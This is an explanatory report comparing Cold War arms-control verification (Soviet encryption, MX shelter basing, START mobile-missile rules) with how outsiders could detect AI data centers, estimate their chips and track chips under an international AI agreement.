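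In early 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling its old silos. Before the United States could complain, the Soviet side admitted that it had not finished with 41 of them. It promised to finish by 1 June and to send no more of the new submarines on sea trials until then. According to the State Department, it kept both promises, though some minor discrepancies remained. The columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, wrote that the work dragged on until October. Graybeal called the delay a clear violation of the dismantling procedures, the only violation he knew of. American intelligence learned more from the Soviet declaration than it had from its own sensors.

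### Encrypted missile tests

Humphrey writes that the Soviet Union began encrypting missile telemetry on a large scale in 1974. According to the Heritage Foundation, telemetry from the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile that SALT I did not limit, at first seemed indecipherable. American analysts eventually decoded some of it and concluded that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. With fuel in place of the ballast, it might have reached intercontinental range. The State Department nonetheless judged in 1979 that encryption had not impeded verification of the Interim Agreement, presumably because that agreement limited launchers, which satellites could count. It also found no evidence that the Soviet Union had modified the SS-20 and was confident that it would detect the tests needed for such a modification.

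SALT II made encryption a much bigger problem because it limited what missiles could do. Each side could introduce only one new type of light ICBM, and a missile counted as new if, among other things, it differed from an existing one by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. The Soviet Union used its allowance on the SS-24 and argued that the SS-25 was not new. If the older missile could throw 1,000 kilograms, the SS-25 could throw no more than 1,050 without counting as new. A camera cannot detect a difference of 50 kilograms. Humphrey doubted that the rule could be checked at all, since American estimates of the size of existing Soviet missiles were reportedly uncertain by 10 per cent.

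In its January 1984 report, the White House found that Soviet encryption deliberately impeded verification. It judged that the encryption violated the legal duty not to defeat the purpose of a signed treaty until 1981, when the United States made clear it would not ratify SALT II, and only a political commitment after that. The White House (1985) repeated the finding a year later. Estimates of the amount of encryption varied. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* put it at more than 90 per cent of the SS-25's test data, while a list that a member of Congress placed in the Congressional Record put Soviet encryption of missile tests at 95 to 100 per cent.

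In January 1984 the White House could call the Soviet SS-25 missile only a "probable" violation of the one-new-type rule. It also accused the Soviet Union of breaking a separate rule for existing single-warhead missiles, which required the re-entry vehicle to make up at least half of the throw-weight so that there was no room to add more warheads later. That accusation rested on the only flight for which the United States had the data. By December 1985, after nearly three years of Soviet tests, the White House was sure enough about the throw-weight to drop "probable" from the first finding.

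Encryption had therefore delayed verification but not prevented it. But the Soviet Union had begun deploying the missile in 1985, so the firm finding came too late to stop the deployment. Perry had warned of this risk in 1977.

In 1979 Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that telemetry would be among the most dangerous subjects to raise in the Commission. To make a useful complaint, the United States would have to say which channels it needed, and this would tell the Soviet Union which ones to hide. If the United States named no channels, the Soviet Union could easily deny the complaint. The Soviet Union maintained that it was fully complying and continued to encrypt its telemetry.

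### The SS-25 and its launcher

In December 1985 the White House also accused the Soviet Union of concealing the association between the SS-25 and its launcher during tests. The declassified finding is a single sentence and includes no evidence.

The link between missile and launch vehicle mattered because the SS-25 travelled by road. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*, said the Soviet Union could keep it in garages with sliding roofs. A satellite can photograph a launch vehicle but not the missile inside the canister on it. A rival learns which vehicle goes with which missile by watching tests, and can then count the vehicles. If the rival never sees the two together, it may count the wrong vehicles.

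The United States had trouble verifying SALT II's outright ban on the SS-16, a mobile ICBM. The missile shared its first two stages with the SS-20, which the Soviet Union was free to deploy. In 1984 the White House concluded that activity at Plesetsk, a test range in northern Russia, was probably a banned SS-16 deployment, but admitted that the evidence was ambiguous.

Tass, the official Soviet news agency, dismissed the December charges as part of an "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*. Deployment continued, and the Commission did not settle the matter. START I eventually addressed it with stricter rules on test ranges and telemetry.

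### A violation in plain sight

The radar at Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia is a useful contrast, because nobody hid it. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. Krasnoyarsk was deep inside the Soviet Union. American satellites photographed the enormous building in 1983, while it was under construction. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted anywhere.

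In January 1984 the White House called the radar "almost certainly" a violation. In 1985 it dropped the qualification, and that December it reported that construction was continuing. The Soviet Union did not agree to dismantle the radar until 1989, when its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, also publicly admitted that it had broken the treaty. The dispute had lasted six years, even though the United States had photographs of the whole site. A ban on concealment can at best let the accuser see the evidence, which may not be enough to make the accused correct the violation.

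### Did the bans work?

Critics thought the language was too loose. The Heritage Foundation argued that the gaps in SALT I were no accident, because they matched missiles the Soviet Union was about to test. The SS-19 supports this argument. In 1972 the United States failed to get an agreed definition of a "heavy" missile, so it announced its own, which set the limit for light missiles at about 70 cubic metres. The SS-19 had a volume of about 100. But the Soviet Union had never accepted the American definition, so it had not broken the agreement. SALT II later made the SS-19 the upper limit for light missiles.

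Graybeal thought loose wording was an advantage in a ban on concealment, because a precise list of forbidden practices would encourage the other side to design around it and would reveal what the accuser relies on. He was right about the second risk, but the encryption dispute is evidence against his first reason. Under the loose wording, the United States could object to almost any encryption and the Soviet Union could reject every objection. The dispute over Minuteman shelters ended better because it produced a specific rule about a specific object.

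The difficulty of proving intent did less damage than the critics feared, because the net and the shelters both came down without anyone admitting a motive. But that difficulty did let the accused side delay, and the United States did so for several years.

The defenders argued that complaints changed behaviour. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in a written answer that in every case the Soviet Union had stopped the practice or later information had removed the concern. That is slightly too strong, since neither happened with the SS-19. But it holds for the net, the launch-control silos and an air-defence radar. The radar had apparently tracked ballistic missiles in flight in 1973 and 1974, against the spirit if not the letter of the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union denied testing the radar in an anti-missile role, citing an American statement that exempted radars used for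 range safety, but the tracking stopped soon after the complaint.

Buchheim added that none of the practices had affected the strategic balance. The most alarming charge, from the list in the Congressional Record, was that the Soviet Union had secretly deployed 100 to 200 SS-16 missiles at Plesetsk. Even 200 would have been only about 8 per cent of the roughly 2,500 missile launchers and bombers that the Soviet Union had when it signed SALT II. That would have been a serious breach, but hardly enough to make a first strike safe. No one can rule out a decisive hidden force that was never found.

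Complaints worked in the 1970s but failed in the 1980s, and Buchheim's testimony suggests that publicity is one explanation. From 1984 the Reagan administration published its charges, and they became part of domestic politics. Time's *A report on arms infractions* reports that Reagan held an outside committee's list of Soviet violations for ten months before sending it to Congress in the middle of the 1984 election campaign. The Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington, dismissed the list as "largely stale claims". Its head, Spurgeon Keeny, later called the December 1985 report an "unbalanced assessment", according to NZPA's *Arms experts fault report*.

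But publicity cannot be the whole explanation, because in June 1985, well after the public accusations had begun, the two sides signed an understanding about operating air-defence radars during missile tests. The White House thought it might prevent further disputes of that kind. Changing how a radar operated during tests was a small concession compared with giving up the SS-25 or revealing its performance. The Soviet Union also had less to gain from a good compliance record once the United States had decided not to ratify SALT II. The evidence fits the view that complaints worked when the accused side could comply without giving up much and still wanted something from the treaty.

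The critics' strongest point was the lack of a penalty. Humphrey argued that detecting violations was meaningless if nobody could force the Soviet Union to comply, and counted delays of two and a half, three and seven years before the United States resolved particular cases. The record after 1980 largely supports him. Reagan asked the Pentagon to propose proportionate responses but kept observing SALT II's limits, a policy that the Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* attacked as one-sided. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* explains that a new American missile submarine was about to begin sea trials, so the United States would have to scrap older missiles or break the limits itself. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by SALT II, citing Soviet violations. Leaving the treaty was the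 only real penalty available, and it also released the Soviet Union from its promise not to conceal.

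## How did states keep survivable weapons without breaking the ban?

The treaties made states show how many weapons they had but let them hide where some of those weapons were at a given moment. A government can check compliance using a total put together over months, but to plan a surprise attack it needs to know where each weapon is that day.

Both sides had reason to let missile positions stay secret. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of a 1981 study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, argues that missiles able to survive an attack make a crisis safer for both governments. Their owner does not have to fire them early to avoid losing them. The rival has less to gain from striking first, and less reason to fear that the owner will.

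To count weapons without locating them, the treaties mostly counted launchers and presumed that each one held a missile. Under START I, a missile removed from its launcher still counted as inside until another replaced it. A rival therefore didn't have to look into every silo, but the count would be too low if a state kept spare missiles beside its launchers. To prevent this, SALT II banned rapid-reload systems and the storage of more missiles at a launch site than normal deployment required, which meant one per launcher.

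### Submarines

Missile submarines were the simplest case, because a rival could count them before they went to sea to hide. SALT II counted a submarine's launch tubes toward its limits once the vessel began sea trials. START I counted them earlier, from the day the hull first entered the water. A submarine with 16 tubes added 16 missiles to the total that day, and they stayed in the total wherever it went.

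Other rules made it harder to keep a missile submarine out of the count. START I forbade underground facilities that missile submarines could enter, so neither side could refit them in a tunnel. It also forbade fitting missile tubes to submarines built for another purpose, since allowing this would have put every attack submarine under suspicion. No more than two missile submarines could be in dry dock within five kilometres of a base at once. Under SALT II, new or converted submarines that carried MIRVed missiles had to look different from the outside.

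The treaties did not require a submarine at sea to report its position or surface for a photograph, but they did not protect it from pursuit either. Christman, an American army officer who favoured ratifying SALT II, explains in *The Selling of SALT* (1979) that the negotiators did not restrict anti-submarine warfare. Limits on it looked attractive in theory, but he thought they would have led to endless arguments over definitions. Each side could keep hunting the other's submarines, whose safety depended on how hard they were to find.

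Surface ships could not be counted and then hidden in the same way, and SALT II banned long-range ballistic missiles on them. According to OTA's chapter, the negotiators could find no formula that allowed adequate verification without making the ships too easy to destroy. If the United States gave its missile ships distinctive features so that satellites could recognise them, Soviet forces could use the same features to track them. If it confined the ships to certain waters, Soviet forces would know where to search. A state can let a rival count an asset without revealing its later location only if the asset can leave the place where it was counted, which a data center cannot do.

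### Two hundred missiles in 4,600 shelters

The American plan for the MX, an ICBM with ten warheads, was the most ambitious attempt to hide missiles on land while leaving them countable. Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten the silos of existing American ICBMs. In September 1979 President Carter chose to hide the new missiles among a much larger number of shelters.

OTA's *MX Missile Basing* (1981) describes the Air Force's plan to build 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah, roughly a mile apart, in 200 clusters of 23. Each cluster would have one missile, 22 decoys and a large truck to shuffle them. The truck would back up to each shelter and insert either the missile or a decoy, and an observer was not supposed to be able to tell which. Large earthen barriers would confine each missile to its cluster unless someone removed them.

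Hiding the missile was difficult because the decoys had to match it on dozens of signs that a sensor might pick up. In OTA's example, a decoy needed the right amount and distribution of metal to defeat a metal detector. OTA regarded this kind of matching as practically a new technology. One breakthrough in detection, perhaps by satellite, could expose all 200 missiles at once.

The decoys were meant to deceive, which seems at odds with a ban on deliberate concealment. The plan could satisfy SALT II only if it hid only the missiles' locations and still allowed their number to be checked. The design therefore included view ports in the shelters so that satellites could check that a cluster held no extra missile. Each check would also reveal where the real missile was, so the truck would have to shuffle the missile and decoys again afterwards.

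### What the attacker and the verifier each had to do

An attacker who did not know which shelters held missiles had to treat all 4,600 as targets. OTA assumed that each Soviet warhead had an 85 per cent chance of destroying the shelter it was aimed at. As long as there are fewer warheads than shelters, the expected number of surviving missiles is

(shelters − 0.85 × warheads) ÷ 23.

For 4,600 shelters and 2,700 warheads, this gives

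(4,600 − 2,295) ÷ 23 = about 100.

Half the missiles survive. If the attacker knew where the missiles were, it could destroy the same hundred with about 118 warheads, since 118 × 0.85 is about 100. Hiding the missiles means the attacker needs 23 times as many warheads, because there are 23 shelters for each missile.

The verifier's job was much smaller, because it could check a sample. Suppose the United States had cheated by putting a second missile in 20 of the 200 clusters. The Soviet Union picks ten clusters at random and looks into all their shelters. The chance that it misses every one of the 20 is

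180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191 = about 0.34.

Opening ten clusters, which hold 230 shelters or 5 per cent of the total, would therefore catch the cheating about two times in three. Opening 27 clusters would raise the chance to about 95 per cent. The ten-cluster check would also expose only a small part of the force, because it would reveal the positions of ten missiles, and only until the trucks shuffled them again.

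The verifier also benefited from time. If it missed something one year, it could look again the next and combine the results. An attacker could not build up knowledge this way, because each shuffle made its information out of date.

But sampling is weak against a cheater who puts all the extra missiles in one place. If the 20 missiles were in a single cluster, ten random checks would have only a 5 per cent chance of finding it. The better safeguard is to watch what goes into the clusters, which the barriers made easier. In *The MX Weapon System* (1981), the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, judged that the primary method of verification should prevent the undetected deployment of additional missiles, and that the view ports appeared unnecessary.

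### Why the shelter plan failed

The Soviet Union objected that the shelters were fixed ICBM launchers, and SALT II banned building more of those. The United States replied that a shelter could not launch anything by itself, because the missile needed a separate launcher, with its own power supply and communications, that would move with it. Under the Soviet reading, the plan would have violated the treaty no matter how well satellites could count the missiles.

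OTA had a different worry, that the Soviet Union might copy the idea. With thousands of empty shelters, and roads and crews already in place, the Soviets could easily deploy stockpiled missiles in a rush. They might also be tempted to add a few secretly, which would be hard to detect once inside. American negotiators would have had to design every counting procedure for MX with a future Soviet system in mind.

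The number of shelters also had to grow with the number of Soviet warheads. OTA assumed that Soviet forces would keep growing as they had in the 1970s, and calculated what it would take for 100 MX missiles to survive. The first row below is the system Carter approved. The costs, in 1980 dollars, are for building the system and running it for ten years.

| Soviet warheads aimed at MX | Shelters needed | Missiles | Cost |
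|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 4,600 | 200 | $43.5 billion |
| 7,000 (possible by 1990) | 8,250 | 360 | $62.4 billion |
| 12,000 (possible by 1995) | 12,500 | 550 | $82.6 billion |

Going from the first row to the second would have cost the United States about $4.4 million for every warhead the Soviet Union added. The Air Force would also have had to decide on the number of shelters years before it knew how many warheads it faced. At the planned rate of about 100 shelters a month, it would not have approached 8,250 shelters until 1992. GAO noted that the original design assumed a Soviet force held within SALT II's limits, and that without a treaty the Soviet Union could build enough weapons to neutralise MX. Hiding missiles in shelters was therefore a poor substitute for a limit on warheads. OTA expected Soviet negotiators to see this and to demand large concessions in return for such a limit.

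By then the plan had little support. It would have brought at least 25,000 construction workers into thinly populated desert. According to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*, some conservatives disliked it as a "SALT dictated basing mode", meaning that the treaty rather than military need had shaped it. President Reagan dropped the shelters in October 1981, so no one found out whether the decoys would have worked. The Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles into existing silos.

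### Opening the garage roofs

The Soviet Union put missiles on trucks. The INF Treaty banned its SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25. The Soviets kept both in garages with sliding roofs, and the missiles' first stages looked alike from the outside, so the United States worried that banned SS-20s might be in garages at SS-25 bases.

Article XII of the INF Treaty let the United States ask the Soviet Union to display its road-mobile intercontinental missiles. Within six hours of a request, the Soviet Union had to open the roofs of all the launcher garages at the chosen base and bring the missiles out on their launchers, unconcealed. Everything had to stay in view until twelve hours after the request. The United States could make six requests a year, for one base at a time. The rule applied to both countries, but only the Soviet Union had such missiles in service.

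Opening a roof gave satellites a much better view, but the request to open it also gave the other state six hours' warning. That was enough time to drive an illegal launcher into the woods, so a display could not prove that no such launcher existed. It did force a cheating state to keep the launcher ready to move and to risk having it photographed on the road.

This right was to end when a treaty on strategic weapons came into force, or after three years at the latest. The three years ran out in June 1991, three and a half years before START I came into force in December 1994.

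### START I's rules for missiles on the road

START I turned the idea into detailed rules. In peacetime, road-mobile launchers had to be kept in "restricted areas" of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. The garages in an area could not have room for more launchers than the owner had declared there. Each restricted area lay inside a "deployment area" of up to 125,000 square kilometres, slightly smaller than England, where the launchers could make routine movements.

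These two sizes gave the verifier a small place to count and the owner a large place to hide. Assume, purely for illustration, that one warhead disables every launcher within four kilometres, an area of about 50 square kilometres. A single warhead could then destroy all ten launchers at home. To cover the whole deployment area, an attacker would need

125,000 ÷ 50 = 2,500 warheads,

or about half of the 4,900 that START I allowed on all of a side's ballistic missiles. The real number would be lower, because heavy launchers cannot cross every bog and forest. Even so, the launchers depended on getting out in time, and a surprise attack that caught them in their garages would have been cheap.

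The treaty allowed two kinds of mass departure. One kind, the exercise dispersal, could last up to 30 days, and a state could hold no more than two in any two calendar years. The state had to notify the other side when the exercise began and ended. During the exercise, the other side could not carry out its usual inspections of the bases involved or ask to see the launchers there. Afterwards, it could inspect a base without needing to know where the launchers had been, and check that those present, plus any that had not yet returned, did not exceed the declared number.

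START I allowed a state to carry out an "operational dispersal" in a crisis, when it believed its forces were in danger and most needed to hide them. The treaty did not limit how long a dispersal lasted or how many weapons took part. The state could suspend inspections, displays and most notifications until it was over. Notifications then had to resume within three days and the right to inspect after four, and the other side could request two extra displays in the following month. A state could declare a crisis in order to cheat. The parties agreed that such dispersals would be rare, but the treaty's main safeguard was that the state had to account for everything afterwards.

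Open displays continued under START I, with more notice and fewer launchers. The host had to begin the display within twelve hours of a request and continue it until eighteen hours after the request, so the launchers were on show for at least six hours, the same minimum as under the INF Treaty. The host had to open the garage roofs and park the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them. At other times the roofs could stay shut, because START I exempted declared missile bases from its ban on concealment.

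Each side could make seven requests a year for displays, divided among road-mobile missiles, rail-mobile missiles and bombers. It could request a display at any one missile base no more than twice. A request for road-mobile launchers could cover at most a tenth of the force, all at one base. For a force of 300, that means 30 launchers, or three full restricted areas. Even a rival that used all seven requests on road-mobile launchers could see at most 210 over the year, and launchers out on the road would not appear.

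For that reason START I supplemented displays with other checks. Every ICBM built for mobile launchers carried a unique identifier, and each side could station monitors at the factories that made them. An unregistered missile in a display would then have been evidence of cheating even if the total looked right. START I also addressed OTA's worry about a sudden rush of stockpiled missiles by allowing no more than 250 spare missiles for mobile launchers and requiring their storage sites to be at least 100 kilometres from the areas where launchers for that type were deployed.

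### Did any treaty ban hardening?

No article of the Interim Agreement, SALT II or START I appears to have banned hardening silos, and hardening did not interfere with counting them. All three agreements allowed states to modernise their weapons within set limits.

The limits on silos concerned their size. SALT II said that modernisation could not increase a silo's original internal volume by more than 32 per cent. That is almost exactly what a silo gains if it becomes 15 per cent wider and no deeper:

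1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32.

This closed the loophole in SALT I, which had allowed an increase of about half. The aim was to keep out larger missiles. A state could still thicken the walls outward or fit a stronger door, though shock-absorbing equipment inside the silo might have used up some of the allowance.

Some rules restricted particular kinds of protected site. START I's ban on tunnels for submarines ruled out a shelter that would have been both hardened and hidden. SALT II's ban on additional fixed launchers would have stopped a state from digging a new set of very deep silos. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 kept missiles off the ocean floor. In each case the objection was to where the weapons were or how many there might be, regardless of how strongly the site was built.

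The test bans affected hardening indirectly, by making it harder for engineers to learn how well a shelter would withstand a real attack. A 1963 treaty ended nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons. OTA considered the resulting technical risk minor compared with the others facing MX, because the United States had learned a great deal from underground tests and from simulations with chemical explosives.

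Hardening silos was legal but becoming less useful. A more accurate warhead explodes closer to the silo, and beyond some point extra concrete does not help. A treaty limiting accuracy might have kept silos survivable, but Christman explains that satellites and other remote sensors could not monitor the parts that determine accuracy, such as gyroscopes and on-board computers. The United States turned to hiding missiles partly because limits on accuracy could not be verified.

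The shelter design that offered better protection could also raise more legal problems. OTA found that upright shelters resisted nuclear effects better than the MX plan's horizontal ones for the same weight of concrete. But an upright shelter looks a lot like a silo, and OTA noted that its status under SALT II would need to be resolved.

### The ABM Treaty and accepted vulnerability

States could harden a missile or hide its position, but the ABM Treaty barred them from defending it with more than a small number of interceptors. In 1974 a protocol cut the permitted defence areas from two to one, leaving each side 100 interceptor launchers. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States chose the missile fields near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Even if every interceptor had destroyed a warhead, 100 of them would have stopped less than 2 per cent of the 6,000 warheads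 that START I later allowed each side.

Both countries thereby left most of their people and weapons open to missile attack. They could tolerate this because each also had submarines at sea that the other could not expect to destroy. Missile defences would have destabilised this arrangement even if they were meant only for protection, because a state with good defences might hope to strike first and then stop the few missiles fired in return.

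The acceptance was incomplete. The treaty did not limit defences against bombers, and both sides kept building missiles accurate enough to destroy silos, including the MX. The United States wanted to hide the MX from a Soviet first strike, but OTA recognised that the missile would also threaten Soviet silos.

The MX plan also gives a rough idea of what the United States gave up under the treaty. The Air Force had considered adding a low-altitude defence system called LoADS, which would have hidden one defence unit in each cluster alongside the missile and the decoys. The unit would try to shoot down the first warhead aimed at the missile. Since the attacker would not know which shelter held the missile, it would have to send two warheads to every shelter, and the system would perform as if it had twice as many shelters.

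OTA quotes Congressional Budget Office estimates that, against the Soviet force thought possible by 1990, building the system would cost about $49 billion without the LoADS missile defence and $44 billion with it. The ABM Treaty forbade LoADS, so obeying it would have added roughly $5 billion to the cost of hiding the missiles. But the treaty also restrained the Soviet Union. OTA warned that if it lapsed, the Soviet Union might build its own defences, and the United States would then need a much larger force to ensure that enough of its warheads got through.

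## How much of an AI data center can a rival see from outside?

A rival can find the largest AI data centers from space and roughly estimate how many chips they hold, but it can learn very little about what the chips are computing. Unlike a missile silo, a data center has more than one use, so a government checking an AI agreement would have to know whether a building is a data center, whether it holds AI chips, and what those chips are doing.

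### Finding the building

The best public evidence of what satellite images can show comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps an open database of AI data centers. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units with large fans stand beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along its sides. A substation is nearby, because nearly every site eventually connects to the grid.

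In one case, the group read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Its analysts searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found that the buildings on it matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

Many of Epoch AI's searches for data centers begin with a news report. In November 2026 the group estimated that its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78 per cent. An intelligence agency should do better, since it has its own satellites and does not have to rely on public sources. But the method benefits from American openness, which also helped Soviet analysts in the 1970s. Companies announce their projects, and local governments often put building and air-quality permits online. A rival looking at China would have fewer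 such documents. Substations there are also often inside plain rectangular buildings, although the cables coming out of them remain visible. Outsiders can still study Chinese sites, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's data center at Horinger.

Some large sites lack obvious outdoor cooling fans, the clearest sign visible from outside. Amazon's standard data center has none, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

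Infrared cameras can detect a data center's heat. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) considered infrared particularly promising for detecting concealed sites, because the heat is difficult to mask. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, claims on a sales page, *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, that its images can confirm that a facility exists and is operating. Epoch AI's analysts sometimes use thermal images from drones to help work out when a site they already know about started running. A smelter gives off a lot of heat too, so an infrared image is better evidence that a building is in use than of what it is used for.

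Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from more angles. But they need access to the airspace, which a state can deny, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out. Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal ran into the same problem in 1955.

### From cooling units to chips

Once analysts have found a data center, they can estimate its size from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, and uses the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. It then calculates the power available to the computing equipment:

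IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power needed to run each chip, including its share of the server and network power.

Estimating a data center's power from its cooling equipment can work very well, but it can also fail badly. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model put the towers' capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Epoch AI suggests that 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the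 true value. Its estimates were closer than that in direct comparisons with known sites, but it had tuned the model on some of the same data.

The type of chip is harder to establish, because a satellite cannot see it. Analysts usually infer it from who owns the building and which chips that company had recently acquired. They then express the total in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents. Applying the factor of 1.4 to the number of chips gives a range from

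199,000 ÷ 1.4 = 142,000 to 199,000 × 1.4 = 279,000.

The range spans 137,000 H100-equivalents. The real uncertainty at Omaha may be smaller, since the estimate also draws on regulatory filings, or larger, since the chip types are also estimates. Either way, a state might be able to under-report a very large site by tens of thousands of chips without creating a clear discrepancy in a rival's satellite images, and this might be less risky than putting the chips in a second, secret building.

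Heavy power use does not prove that a building holds AI chips, either. Ordinary cloud data centers also have cooling units and generators, and cryptocurrency mines draw a steady load day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official American count of 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW.

### What are the chips doing?

A rival outside the data center can see almost nothing of what the chips are computing. During a training run, the chips constantly exchange updates to the model. This traffic is distinctive, but it stays on the data center's internal network. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the traffic that leaves the building is modest and intermittent, and at best a weak signal.

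Outsiders can be unsure even of who uses a site. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as "speculative", even though Google owns the chips there.

Power data can set an upper limit on how much computing a site has done. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting a site's energy use into an approximate number of operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed for a year could perform about 6 × 10²⁶. If an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁷ operations, a rival could conclude that this site had not broken the limit by itself within the year. But it could not tell from power data whether the chips had trained one large model or answered millions of customers' questions. To find out, it would probably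 need access to the site or the chips.

### How small can a hidden site be?

The most explicit estimates of how a site's size affects detection come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide, and think intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. They call the prospects unclear at 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. These estimates are judgments, which the researchers did not test by searching for sites.

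Koopmanschap and Barten give physical reasons why smaller sites are harder to spot. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres, but it draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and a site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

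Koopmanschap and Barten also report one measurement, from a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centers in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample is too small to establish that the boundary is at 10 MW, and a program that recognises known data centers may also flag many ordinary buildings when it searches a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip threshold rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

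How much a missed site matters depends on how quickly it could break the agreement. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in 2025. They assume that each H100 runs at half its maximum speed, or about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. For 16 chips, this gives

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵) = about 63 million seconds,

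or two years. The time falls in proportion to the number of chips. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to a limit of 10²⁷ operations, which two other proposals have suggested.

| H100-equivalents | Chance of finding the site, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 3 hours | 117 days |
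| 10,000 | Probably findable | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Difficult | 117 days | 320 years |
| 16 | Likely to be very difficult | 2 years | 2,000 years |

A rival might never find a site of 1,000 chips, which could break a limit of 10²⁴ in twelve days. The same site would need 32 years to break a limit of 10²⁷. To break that limit within a few months, a state would need about 100,000 chips, in one place or several. Satellites could therefore be much more useful for enforcing the looser limit.

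But the looser limit may not stay adequate for long. Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect that an agreement would have to lower its limit over time to cover the same dangers. Smaller sites, which satellites are worst at finding, would then matter more.

There is also less time to react than there was with missiles. In 1979 Milburn and Watman could assume that a major weapons program took about ten years. Epoch AI says the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. A training run of 28 hours, or even twelve days, could be over before anyone had interpreted the photographs, so the warning would have to come from the construction of the site, which a cluster of 100 chips may not need, or from the purchase of its chips.

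### Following the chips instead

Because small sites are so hard to find, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends focusing on tracking the chips. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so it is easier to follow the chips from the factory than to search a country for the buildings that hold them.

Sales records already account for most chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data, which trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. That leaves

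20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million.

About 1.1 million of these are in a general category for China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. The two researchers expect that further work could trace many of them, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A single cluster of a million H100s would draw about a gigawatt and be very hard to hide, so the figure is more useful as a bound on all hidden sites together, such as a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each.

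The bound is also weaker than it looks for an agreement between rival governments. Knowing which company bought a chip does not show where the chip is now, and a government determined to cheat could take chips from companies under its control. Scher and colleagues also think smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and the width of that range shows how unreliable the records become once chips leave legal trade.

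Customs and financial records can help a rival detect undeclared data centers. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for chip imports that far exceed what a country's declared sites need, and requiring banks to flag large purchases of AI hardware. Customs data reveal much less about a country that makes its own chips.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to model how many chips a secret programme could obtain. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In a passage quoted in the discussion below *Additional research for Plan A*, the group also estimates that if China began a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between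 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80 per cent interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence.

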